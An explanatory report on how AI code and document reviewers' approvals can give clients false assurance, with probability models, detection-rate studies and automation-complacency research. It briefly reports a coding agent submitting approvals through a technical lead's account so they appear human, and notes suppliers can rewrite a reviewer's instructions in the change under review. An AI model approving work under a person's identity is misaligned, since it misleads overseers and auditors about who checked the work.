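# False assurance when buyers accept work because an AI reviewer approved it

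## What an AI approval is and who relies on it

An AI reviewer is an AI system that examines finished work for defects and reports findings, a verdict or both. The work may be code, a contract or a financial analysis. An approval, or sign-off, is a verdict that the work is ready to use, merge or deliver. A client who learns that an AI reviewer approved a delivery has some reason to trust the work and may check it less. The client has false assurance if their confidence in the work exceeds what the checks behind it justify.

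AI review is already routine in software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company about pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers submit for review before they are merged into a project's main version. It found that 93 percent had seen an AI bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82 percent had used AI for review themselves. These developers were reviewing their colleagues' work, and research on the subject mostly concerns people in that position, such as inspectors, programmers and code reviewers. We therefore have to infer what happens to clients from evidence about separate steps.

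### One delivery, from supplier to client

Suppose a wholesaler hires a software firm to build a billing module. The firm is the supplier, and the wholesaler is the client, or buyer, who pays for the work and relies on it. One of the firm's developers writes the part that handles returned goods, mostly with a coding agent, and opens a pull request. An AI reviewer points out a missing check for blank customer records and a function that duplicates an existing one. The developer fixes both and asks for another review, and the AI reviewer approves the change.

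A senior engineer at the firm opens the pull request, sees the approval, scrolls for two minutes and merges the change. The engineer has given it little scrutiny, meaning the attention and effort a person puts into looking for defects. The pull request had waited three days before the engineer opened it, so the recorded review time is three days, but waiting time doesn't measure scrutiny.

In May the firm delivers the module and states in a cover note that every change has passed AI review. The wholesaler's operations manager, who does not read code, runs a few test invoices, reads the note and signs the acceptance form. Acceptance is the contractual act by which a client agrees that delivered work conforms to the contract. It can be express, as with her signature, or deemed, as when a contract treats ten days of silence as acceptance.

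In January the wholesaler begins its first new financial year since it started using the module. Before crediting a return, the module checks whether it has already done so, but the check covers only the current financial year. The module therefore credits returns again in January that it had already credited in December, and several hundred customers receive the extra money before anyone notices.

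The double credit is an escaped defect, meaning that neither the AI reviewer nor any person caught it before the client accepted the work. It may or may not also be a latent defect, which a reasonable examination at delivery would not have revealed. The firm could argue that any competent tester would have tried a return across the year end. The wholesaler could answer that nobody expects that of an operations manager with a handful of test invoices. Records can establish that a defect escaped, but classifying it as latent requires deciding how much examination was reasonable. The client's remedies after acceptance can depend on that decision.

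### Findings, verdicts and approvals that count

"Passed AI review" is a vague phrase because an AI reviewer can produce three different outputs. It can produce findings, which are comments on particular lines or clauses. It can show a person a verdict, which is an opinion on whether the work is ready that the person is free to ignore. Or it can give an approval that satisfies a rule which would otherwise hold the work back until a human signed. For a contract, these outputs would be a list of risky clauses, a message to the lawyer that the draft looks ready, and the release of the draft for signature with no lawyer involved.

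GitHub, where many software teams store and review their code, has an AI reviewer called Copilot that already left findings. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced two additions in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Every Copilot review now includes an approval assessment, which states whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve but does not count toward merging. Administrators may also let Copilot submit an approval that does count toward the number a team requires before a merge.

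Copilot's ability to give an approval that counts is off by default. In its user instructions, GitHub describes the default as a "Comment" review rather than an "Approve" or "Request changes" review. A company can forbid counting approvals across all its projects or leave the choice to lower-level administrators. Those in charge of a single repository (a project's store of code) can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. For example, a team could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but leave billing code to people.

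New code also affects the two outputs differently. If the author adds code after Copilot has given an approval that counts, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a colleague's. But according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reviews a pull request only once unless somebody asks for another review or sets it to review every update. An assessment can therefore describe an earlier version of the code than the one that merges, and someone who sees "ready to approve" on the page would have to compare the dates to find out.

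In early December, approvals were still a preview feature and still off by default. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a changelog entry of 6 November, describes an update that lists the files Copilot skipped under one heading, "Files not reviewed", and lets users report an approval assessment they disagree with. Copilot does not review dependency management files, which can matter because they list the outside packages a program relies on. A pull request can therefore have Copilot's approval and still include a file that Copilot never examined.

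On 17 November, GitHub added a setting called Adaptive, which lets Copilot judge the complexity and risk of each pull request and pick one of three levels of effort, Lite, Balanced or Max (second changelog entry, GitHub's *Copilot code review*, 2026). GitHub estimates that reviews at those levels find 57, 61 and 67 percent of the real issues, respectively (reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, 2026). Each review shows the level Copilot used, but a client who hears only that Copilot approved the change doesn't know which level it was.

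Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a comparable product that splits the job among separate agents. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes Code Review, which posts findings; PR Steward, which fixes problems but is not meant to approve anything; and Claude Approvals, which applies a policy the team writes in a repository file. The policy can, for instance, require two people for billing code and let Claude approve routine changes on its own.

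Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation lists ways a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. A policy may require only one person, who can be the author. Claude's approval may be the only approval GitHub requires. And a rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a code review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Teams can prevent this by making the approval wait until Code Review passes. If they haven't, they can truthfully tell a client that an AI approved the code even though no AI checked it for defects.

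### Who ran the review

In the wholesaler's case, the supplier ran the review, so it chose the tool, the level of effort and the instructions. A supplier using Copilot can even edit the instructions in the pull request under review, because Copilot reads a project's custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub offers this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it also lets the supplier adjust what the reviewer looks for in the supplier's own work. Unless the supplier hands over the review record, including the findings, the effort level and the skipped files, the client knows only that the supplier reports an approval.

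A supplier's reasons for using an AI reviewer may also differ from the client's reasons for trusting one. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (merged changes that are later undone). Anthropic reports that between June and September the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by over 40 percent.

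But Claude's review was one layer of a broader process on that team, so the fall in reverts can't be credited to the AI reviewer alone. Reverts also reflect only the defects that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A fault like the wholesaler's, which stays hidden from May to January, would not show up in a comparison of June with September. The Claude Code team also runs the product it builds, so it has to deal with its own mistakes. A supplier may be less affected by its mistakes once the client has accepted the work.

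A client that runs the review picks the tool, sees every finding and can have the reviewer compare the work with the client's own requirements. It also knows which version the reviewer examined, because it supplied that version. But the client often lacks material the reviewer needs. Copilot, for example, analyzes a whole repository to put a change in context, and a client who receives a working system without the source code has no repository to give it. Running the review removes the supplier's influence over the result, but the client still has to judge how much an approval shows, and can misread it.

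A third party, such as a testing firm or an auditor, is not trying to sell the work. The client can learn from its report who chose the scope, which version the reviewer examined and what the review left out, but only if the report specifies these points. If the third party works from the supplier's records, it inherits any errors in them. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup that was preparing for an outside audit of its controls. The startup required someone other than the author to approve each change. Yet for 71 of 263 merges, or 27 percent, the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded each of these approvals as the lead's own. The figure comes from one small company and does not show how common the practice is, but the case does show that a client can rely on an AI approval while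 believing that a person gave it.

### Complacency and bias

Research on automation has two terms for how a machine's check can affect the person who reviews the work next. Automation complacency is monitoring or checking less because you expect a machine to have done the job. The senior engineer would be complacent if she skipped the code for returns because she assumed the AI reviewer had checked it. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it failed to flag. She would show bias if she read the code, wondered about the year end, and dropped the question because the AI reviewer had raised nothing.

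The defect escapes either way. A researcher has to know what the engineer looked at to tell the two cases apart, and merge records don't include that. Checking less is not always a mistake. If a reviewer reliably catches misspelled names, a person loses nothing by no longer looking for them.

Newman and colleagues collected many reports of hasty review, though these don't necessarily show complacency. Among developers who could compare, 47 percent said that since AI-assisted coding arrived they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19 percent said they did so less often. Pressure to review faster had risen for 42 percent and fallen for 13 percent. One of the 24 developers they interviewed said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said that many people rubber-stamp pull requests.

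However, these developers mostly blamed the number and size of the pull requests and the rush to handle them. They mentioned trust in a machine's verdict less often, and 89 percent of those who answered a question about AI-written comments said they had checked whether the comments were valid. These are self-reports from about 9 percent of the people the researchers invited, and the survey closed on 21 August 2026, before GitHub introduced AI approvals that count. The study is decent evidence that scrutiny is under strain inside a software company, but it did not test whether an approval lowers scrutiny further, and it included no clients.

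### From approval to loss

For the wholesaler to end up out of pocket, a chain of four links had to hold.

1. The AI reviewer approved work that still contained a defect.
2. The people who came after it looked less carefully, or gave the approval too much weight, and missed the defect too.
3. The approval reached the client as a line in a cover note, without the effort level or the list of skipped files.
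4. The client accepted the work, and the cost of the defect stayed with it.

Breaking any one of them would have helped. For example, a year-end test by the senior engineer would have broken the second, and a warranty making the firm pay for such errors would have broken the fourth, even though the defect would remain.

A lapse in scrutiny, an escaped defect and false assurance can each occur without the others. The engineer might skim code that happens to be sound, or study the returns code for an hour and still miss the fault. The operations manager might have far too much confidence in a module that never goes wrong. The difference matters when interpreting experiments, because recording where people look measures scrutiny and asking how sure they feel measures confidence, but neither method counts defects.

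Suppose a module contains 100 defects and an engineer working alone finds half of them, so 50 escape. Now add an AI reviewer that finds 60 before she starts. If she still finds half of the remaining 40, 20 escape. If she skims and finds only one in ten of them, 36 escape. The client is still better off than it was without the AI reviewer, but it has false assurance if it assumes she read as carefully as before, because it expects 20 escaped defects and has 36.

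## What an approval implies about the defects that remain

The wholesaler's operations manager accepted the billing module after reading that every change had passed AI review. The approvals made serious defects less likely, but she couldn't judge how likely they still were without knowing how often this supplier's work contains them and how much more likely the AI reviewer is to approve sound work than defective work.

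### From an approval to a probability

Let p be the chance that a delivery contains a serious defect before anyone reviews it. Let m be the chance that the AI reviewer approves a delivery that has such a defect, and a the chance that it approves a sound one. Suppose p is 0.20, m is 0.60 and a is 0.90, and picture 100 deliveries. Twenty are defective, and the reviewer approves 12 of those. Eighty are sound, and it approves 72. Of the 84 approved deliveries, 12 are defective, which is about 14 percent. In symbols:

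P(defect | approved) = p·m / (p·m + (1−p)·a)

The fraction is the share of all deliveries that are both defective and approved, divided by the share of all deliveries that are approved.

The approval has therefore lowered the chance of a serious defect from one in five to one in seven. A refusal would have changed it much more, raising it to one in two, because eight of the 16 deliveries that the reviewer refuses have a serious defect.

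The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the review, the odds of a defect are 1 to 4. An approval multiplies them by m/a, which here is two-thirds, giving odds of 1 to 6. The change in the odds depends only on this ratio. If a reviewer approves everything, m and a both equal 1, and its approval leaves the odds unchanged. A reviewer that rejects 40 percent of deliveries at random looks strict, but its approval also leaves the odds unchanged, because m and a both equal 0.6.

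The share of approved work that is defective also depends heavily on p. If the same reviewer checks a careful supplier with p at 0.05, about 3 percent of the approved work is defective. For a careless supplier with p at 0.50, the figure is 40 percent, even though both suppliers could send their clients identical cover notes.

Suppliers rarely hand over work that their own reviewer has refused. The software firm, for example, fixed what the AI reviewer had flagged and asked again. Suppose a supplier correctly repairs the eight defective deliveries that the reviewer refused, and then gets approval for all 100. Twelve are still defective because the reviewer missed their defects. But if a supplier resubmits refused work unchanged, the approval loses most of its value. With up to three independent attempts per delivery, the reviewer would eventually approve 94 percent of defective deliveries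 and nearly all sound ones, so 19 percent of approved deliveries would be defective.

### Adding a person

The supplier's senior engineer also looked at the change. How much this second check adds depends on what the engineer catches after the AI review, though a client will usually assume that two checks are better than one.

It is easier here to count defects than deliveries. A person working alone catches a share h of the defects. The AI reviewer catches a share c, and we'll assume that somebody fixes whatever it catches. Of the defects that the AI reviewer missed, the person then catches a share h′. (The two ways of counting are connected. If a delivery has exactly one serious defect and the reviewer approves whenever it finds nothing, then m is 1−c, so an m of 0.60 goes with a c of 0.40.)

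Without the AI reviewer, a share 1−h of the defects escapes. With it, 1−c get past the machine and 1−h′ of those get past the person, so the share that escapes is (1−c)(1−h′). Adding the AI reviewer makes matters worse only if (1−c)(1−h′) is larger than 1−h, which rearranges to:

h′ < (h−c) / (1−c)

Suppose a person working alone catches 60 percent of defects and an AI reviewer catches 40 percent. When the two are used together, the person must still catch at least one-third (0.20/0.60) of the defects the AI reviewer missed, or the supplier would have done better without the tool. If the person catches only a quarter of them, 45 percent of all defects escape, compared with 40 percent before.

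A client who hears about both checks, and assumes they are complete and independent, would expect 24 percent of defects to escape, because 60 percent would get past the AI reviewer and 40 percent of those would get past the engineer. The false assurance is the gap between that 24 percent and the 45 percent that do escape. Few clients will do this calculation, but anyone who feels much safer because two reviewers signed off is relying on something like it. How much the gap costs the client depends on who pays for defects found after acceptance.

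The table varies the example. In every row the person working alone would catch 60 percent and let 40 percent escape.

| Situation | c | h′ | Escape with AI review | Client expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person as effective as before | 0.40 | 0.60 | 24% | 24% |
| Break-even | 0.40 | 0.33 | 40% | 24% |
| Running example | 0.40 | 0.25 | 45% | 24% |
| Stronger AI reviewer, same person | 0.72 | 0.25 | 21% | 11% |
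| Stronger AI reviewer, person stops looking | 0.72 | 0 | 28% | 11% |

Once the AI reviewer catches more defects than the person would have caught alone, the threshold for h′ drops below zero, so using the reviewer can't increase the number of escaped defects, even if the person stops reviewing entirely. The client can still have false assurance, as with the earlier module of 100 defects. In the last row, 28 percent of defects escape, but the client expects 11 percent.

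There are two reasons why h′ might be lower than h. The person may search less carefully because a machine has already checked. Or the person may search as carefully as before, but the remaining defects are harder to find.

### How much AI reviewers catch

The best current figures are for code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review agents on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, was 47.7 percent, so the best rate has probably changed again since the tests. GitHub's own estimates for Copilot are similar, at 57 to 67 percent depending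 on the effort level. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found about a third of the bugs.

A client buying custom software should probably expect less than the headline figure. Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company, where performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent. Only 23 percent of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider project or a test run. A billing module written around one wholesaler's returns policy looks more like the private code in this respect. Agents also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file, but they were better at finding severe bugs than minor ones.

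Across the frontier models, the agents opened the file that contained the bug in 96 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56 percent. A supplier's statement that the AI reviewer examined every file may therefore be true even if the reviewer missed many defects.

The closest figures for written analysis come from tests on scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. The errors were deliberately hard, since Litvak had discarded a first batch that the models found too easily. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't calculate from these results alone how much an approval lowers the chance that defects remain.

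The share of defects an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the machine-learning papers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11 percent when its only instruction was one sentence asking for a referee report, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81 percent. With Claude Opus 4.7 working as an agent, changing only the instructions raised detection from 34 to 73 percent. All of these would count as AI review in a cover note. If we set c to 11 and then 81 percent in the running example, with one defect per defective delivery, approved work has a 20 percent chance of being defective with the weakest reviewer and a 5 percent chance with the strongest.

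Contracts look harder, though the evidence is thinner. *ContractScrub* tests how well AI models find the drafting errors that lawyers check for just before signature, such as misused defined terms and wrong cross-references. Only one frontier model found more than 60 percent of the errors, averaged over the categories. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual training of AI models, describes the test material as 3,014 items in 44 contracts, in which nine lawyers with at least eight years' practice recorded the existing defects and added more.

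Models do better on narrower questions. *ContractEval* (2025) asked models to find a named type of clause in a contract, and the proprietary models wrongly answered that there was none between 1 and 7 percent of the time. Judging whether a clause is bad is harder than finding it. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) introduces a small model specialized for Japanese law and asks it to identify risks to the client and points to negotiate in clauses from a counterparty. With extra training on contracts, the model covered 24 percent of the points in checklists drawn from official commentary. A client could easily mistake either task for a full contract review.

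A high detection rate can also be worthless if the reviewer flags nearly everything, and the clearest case comes from contracts. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On one of their two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 90 to 96 percent of the contracts that did, depending on the kind of discrepancy. But it answered yes for nearly every contract, so only about half of its yes answers were correct, and its overall accuracy was between 47 and 50 percent. Newer models may well do better, but a supplier could have advertised this one as catching over 90 percent of flawed contracts.

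At least one current study measures AI review of both defective and sound financial analysis. In *VADE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra checked 50 finance tasks, each with a reference analysis and its source documents. Experts had found problems in five, and both models flagged all five. Claude Fable 5.2 also flagged nine other tasks, and GPT-6 Astra seven, in which human review did not confirm a problem. If those tasks are counted as sound, the approval rate for sound work, a, was 0.80 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.84 for GPT-6 Astra, and the approval rate for defective work, m, was zero for both.

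Five problems is a very small sample, though. A reviewer that catches only 55 percent of such problems would still catch all five about one time in 20. With that catch rate and the lower value of a, an approval would only cut the chance of a problem from 10 percent to about 6 percent. These models could also reopen the official sources and redo the calculations, which an AI reviewer with only the finished report can't do.

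The 40 percent catch rate in the running example is therefore lower than what the best code reviewers achieve and higher than what some tools on the market achieve. The figures support the link between an approval and the defects that remain, but they do not measure what a client who received these approvals would have believed.

### Why two checks miss the same defects

The client who expected 24 percent of defects to escape had multiplied two miss rates. Multiplying them is valid only if the engineer is as likely to catch a defect that the AI reviewer missed as any other defect. She is usually less likely to, because some defects are hard for anyone to catch.

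We can calculate this from the code benchmark. Human reviewers had caught half of its bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half only afterwards. The best agent caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. So the agent missed 281 out of 1,000 bugs, and human reviewers had caught 102 of those 281, or 36 percent. In the terms used above, h is 0.50 and h′ is 0.36.

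The human reviewers had not seen this agent's verdict, so the whole drop comes from the difficulty of the remaining bugs, not from reviewers relaxing. Together the agent and the humans caught 82.1 percent of the bugs, so about 18 percent escaped, compared with the 14 percent that two independent checks would have missed. The even split between the two kinds of bug partly reflects how the researchers assembled the set, so the 50 percent shouldn't be read as a general human catch rate. The overlap between the two checks is more informative, and it is moderate. The combination still caught far more bugs than either check alone.

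Several AI reviewers can also miss the same error. In Litvak's test, all the systems combined caught 93 of the 100 errors, far more than the best single system, so different models clearly catch different errors. But if the eleven systems on the leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of an error getting past all of them would have been roughly one in 6,500. We would then expect none of the 100 to get past every system, but seven did. Running the same model three times on the same papers found no additional errors.

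Zubeldia and colleagues measured the overlap directly, using a correlation that is 0 when two reviewers catch the same errors only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they catch exactly the same errors. It ranged from 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of systems. A second AI reviewer therefore catches some additional errors, but fewer than a client would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

One popular explanation for why an AI reviewer misses the same defects as an AI author is that the two had similar training. If a supplier writes code with one Claude model and reviews it with another, the reviewer may have the same gaps in knowledge as the author. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) makes this argument and adds that a reviewer given only the code has no statement of what the code was supposed to do. The reviewer can check whether the code is consistent with itself,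 but if the author misunderstood the client's requirement, the code may be consistent and still wrong.

Zietsman tested the idea in three small experiments. Each experiment used five short Python functions with one planted bug per function, and every reviewer examined each function five times.

In the first experiment, Claude reviewed code that Claude had written, and the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule. The reviewer caught the bug in all 25 reviews, even though it came from the same model family as the author. Zietsman acknowledges that this result counts against the simple form of the shared-training argument.

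In the second, the code broke a convention of some profession. At first, comments in the code stated the convention. After Zietsman replaced these with neutral descriptions, Claude caught three of the bugs in all five reviews, another in four, and another in none. The bug it never caught was in a function that estimates interest rates between known points. The function drew a straight line between them, but the bond market's convention uses logarithms. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted and then declared the implementation correct.

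In the third experiment, four reviewers from three model families each reviewed five new functions five times, for 100 reviews in total. By our count, they caught the bug in 57. One function broke a medical coding rule that codes for external causes of injury can't be the main diagnosis, and the reviewers missed this in all 20 reviews. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught the swap, and it did so every time. Claude stated the swapped values as the correct rules in all five of its reviews.

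The samples are tiny, Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis, and two of the four reviewers in the third experiment were built on Anthropic models. Automated tests caught every bug, but the person who wrote them knew where the bugs were. The experiments are better evidence that reviewers miss bugs because they lack a requirement than because they share a model family with the code's author. Switching to a different family solved the fuel problem, but it didn't help with the medical coding rule and wasn't needed for the leap year. When Claude had the convention in writing, it could compare the code with it.

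Other evidence is mixed on whether using different model families helps. Zietsman cites Ma and colleagues, who found that the errors of AI-written tests clustered tightly while human errors were spread widely. But when Yang and colleagues merged three reviews of each pull request into one, three different models did slightly worse than three runs of a single model. The merging step may have discarded good findings, so this doesn't prove that variety is useless. A client still shouldn't assume that reviews by two different AIs are two independent checks.

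Developers can also mislead the reviewer without meaning to. In one task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described what the condition was meant to do. In another, Claude Opus 5 assumed the defective line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. If the wholesaler's developer had written "prevents double credits" above the faulty check, an AI reviewer and the senior engineer might both have taken the comment as confirmation that the check worked.

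### Omissions

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. In one case, Litvak deleted the disclosures about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and the statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers picked the results that suited them.

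Omissions are harder to spot than errors in the text. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, includes a drinking-water project with a planned duration of 180 hours instead of 180 calendar days. Anyone who knows how long construction takes can spot that mistake by reading the document. The same benchmark includes documents that leave out the qualifications a bidder must have. These have no odd sentence to notice, so a reviewer has to know that the qualifications belong there. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is fabricated, but can discover that a draft ignores a controlling case only by redoing the research.

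The most careful measurement comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, in which Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI reviewers that compare a doctor's note with the transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and measured how often the reviewer scored the flawed note lower. Random guessing would get 50 percent right. Eight versions of the reviewer got between 79 and 94 percent of the pairs right when the error was something added or altered, but between 50 and 63 percent when it was an omission. A second model family showed the same weakness.

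In practice, a reviewer sees one note, without an error-free copy to compare it with. Under these conditions, the best of the eight versions flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of complete notes. It therefore passed 91.7 percent of the notes with an omission (m) and 93.5 percent of the complete ones (a). With p still at 0.20, the formula shows that an approval lowers the chance of an omission from 20 percent to 19.7 percent. The approval was therefore almost no evidence that a note was complete, although the same reviewer was good at catching invented or altered content.

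Neither telling the reviewer to look for missing information nor asking it eight times fixed this. Having it first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped. One version of this, which also gave the reviewer more room to reason, flagged 36.9 percent of notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of complete ones. With the same p, an approval from this version would lower the chance of an omission to about 14 percent.

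The exact rates may not carry over to contracts or code, because the test used clinical notes and ran the eight weak versions without extended reasoning. The direction of the effect is consistent with Litvak's result and with the better scores on contracts when a model was told which clause to look for.

People also miss many omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. If this holds elsewhere, a person who actually examines the work is a useful second check for omissions, the defects that AI reviewers handle worst.

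The listing method needs a source for its list. For a doctor's note this is the transcript, and for delivered work it would be the client's requirements. The wholesaler could have written "the module must never credit the same return twice, including across a year end", and an AI reviewer could then have checked the code against that line. If the specification didn't mention the year end, the list wouldn't have included it.

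## Why people inspect less carefully after a machine has checked

Psychologists in Berlin gave two groups of people circuit boards with the same defects and told only one group that a machine had already checked the boards. Researchers need this design to tell whether people search less carefully after a machine has checked or just face harder defects.

### The circuit-board experiment

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to search images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Their analysis covers 42 people, about half of whom worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with the defects it had found marked in red. The researchers told this group to look for defects the robot had missed and to remove any wrong marks. The robot had inspected nothing, and the researchers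 had decided in advance which defects to mark, but everyone had watched it hover over a tray of boards and appear to photograph them.

Both groups saw the same 320 images in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The images were blurred, and participants could sharpen only a small square at a time by moving the mouse over it. This let the software record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long they took. The robot's marks were perfect in the first three blocks, but it missed five of the 24 defects in the fourth.

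People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working with the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups searched in much the same way. On average they uncovered between 87.5 and 92 percent of the image area, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last two. They also gave similar answers about their effort, saying they had worked hard, felt responsible for the task and done a very good job.

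Because both groups faced the same five defects, the gap can't come from the robot leaving the hard ones behind. But the experiment was small, and the direction of the gap is more believable than its exact size. The evidence for the gap is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. That value seems to come from a one-sided test, which tests for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would put it at 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The formal comparisons of area and time also leave out the fourth block, although its averages look similar too.

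Suppose these rates held generally. A person alone would catch 84 percent of defects, and a person following the robot would catch 66 percent of what it missed. By the break-even formula, the robot would then need to catch about 53 percent of defects for the pair to beat a lone inspector:

1 − (1 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.53

This calculation assumes that somebody fixes everything the robot marks and that the five missed defects were typical. They may have been slightly easier than most, since people working alone found only about 80 percent of defects over the whole experiment. Using 80 percent for the lone inspector lowers the break-even point to about 41 percent. The calculation also assumes that people would search no more carefully after a poor robot than after a good one, which is doubtful. Participants had watched this robot correctly mark 72 defects in a row before its first miss.

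The robot in the experiment caught about 95 percent of the defects, far above either threshold. If participants left its correct marks in place, each person and robot together missed about 1.7 of the 96 defects, far fewer than the 19 or so that a person missed alone. But a client who assumed that the second inspector was as careful as someone working alone would have expected only 0.8 missed defects, less than half the real number.

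The margin is much smaller if the AI reviewer catches 61 percent of defects, GitHub's estimate for Copilot's middle effort level. At the circuit-board rates, 13 percent of defects would escape both the AI reviewer and the engineer, versus 16 percent for the engineer alone. If the AI reviewer caught only a third of defects, as the small model did in the tests by Yang and colleagues, 23 percent would escape. Nobody knows whether these human rates apply to code, so the figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the tool's quality.

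### What an activity log can prove

Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people working with the robot kept uncovering each board but paid less attention to what they uncovered, which they call looking but not seeing. They recorded mouse movements and not attention, so this is an inference, but they cite two earlier studies that fit it. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people using an automated assistant opened the information they needed to detect its error, but missed the error and had no idea what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots scanned the display that showed which automatic mode their aircraft was in, but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

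This is a problem for anyone who wants proof that a review took place. Suppose the wholesaler had asked the software firm for evidence that its senior engineer reviewed the returns code. If the engineer had been more diligent, the firm could have produced a log showing that she opened every changed file, scrolled to the end of each and spent 25 minutes doing it. But the two groups in Berlin were almost indistinguishable on comparable measures, and one still missed more than twice as many of the five defects as the other.

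A log can still show that a review did not happen. The engineer in the example scrolled for two minutes, which is too short to examine a substantial billing change. But a longer visit to the page would be poor evidence that she thought about what happens at the end of the financial year.

### Competing tasks and shared effort

The oldest explanation for complacency is that people are busy with other tasks. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

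On this account, complacency is an often sensible way to ration attention. If the senior engineer has six pull requests to review before lunch and an AI reviewer has approved four, she will probably spend most of the morning on the other two. This is a mistake only if she overestimates how much the approvals cover.

Workload can't be the whole explanation, because the people inspecting circuit boards had only one task. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 more recent studies and notes that over-reliance also occurs when people do one thing at a time. It suggests that the more mental effort it takes to check whether the machine is right, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. Delivered work is often very hard to check. You can see a cracked capacitor if you look at it properly, but to see the wholesaler's fault you would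 have to know when its financial year ends and trace which earlier credits the code can find.

Another explanation is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than you would alone. Research on human teams has found more of it when a partner performs well, when two people's work overlaps, and when nobody can tell who contributed what. Much of that applies to an engineer who reviews code after a capable AI reviewer. She is repeating its work, and if she finds nothing, nobody can tell how hard she looked.

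The best experiment on this used a human partner rather than a machine. Cymek and Manzey (2022), as described by Cymek and colleagues, had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person learned that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone. Complacency may therefore not be peculiar to AI review, and a firm that replaced its AI reviewer with an excellent human one might still see some of it in whoever checked next.

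Evidence that people loaf when working with robots is mixed, though. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. Output did not differ, but people working with the robot tended to report the least effort.

People may also search less carefully before the machine's check if they know it is coming. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues. People who expected a computer to mark suspicious areas afterwards covered less of the image in their own first search than people with no computer aid. If developers behave the same way, they will check their own code less once an AI reviewer is in place, so more defects will enter the review. An increase in the share of defects caught could then overstate how much the code the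 client receives has improved.

### Rare defects

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they have no machine to rely on. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, which Kunar summarizes, people searching displays for a target missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did.

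People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare for two reasons. They stop searching each display sooner, and eye-tracking shows that they are more likely to never look directly at the target. They also need more evidence before they report a target, so they don't report some ambiguous shapes that they would have flagged when targets were common.

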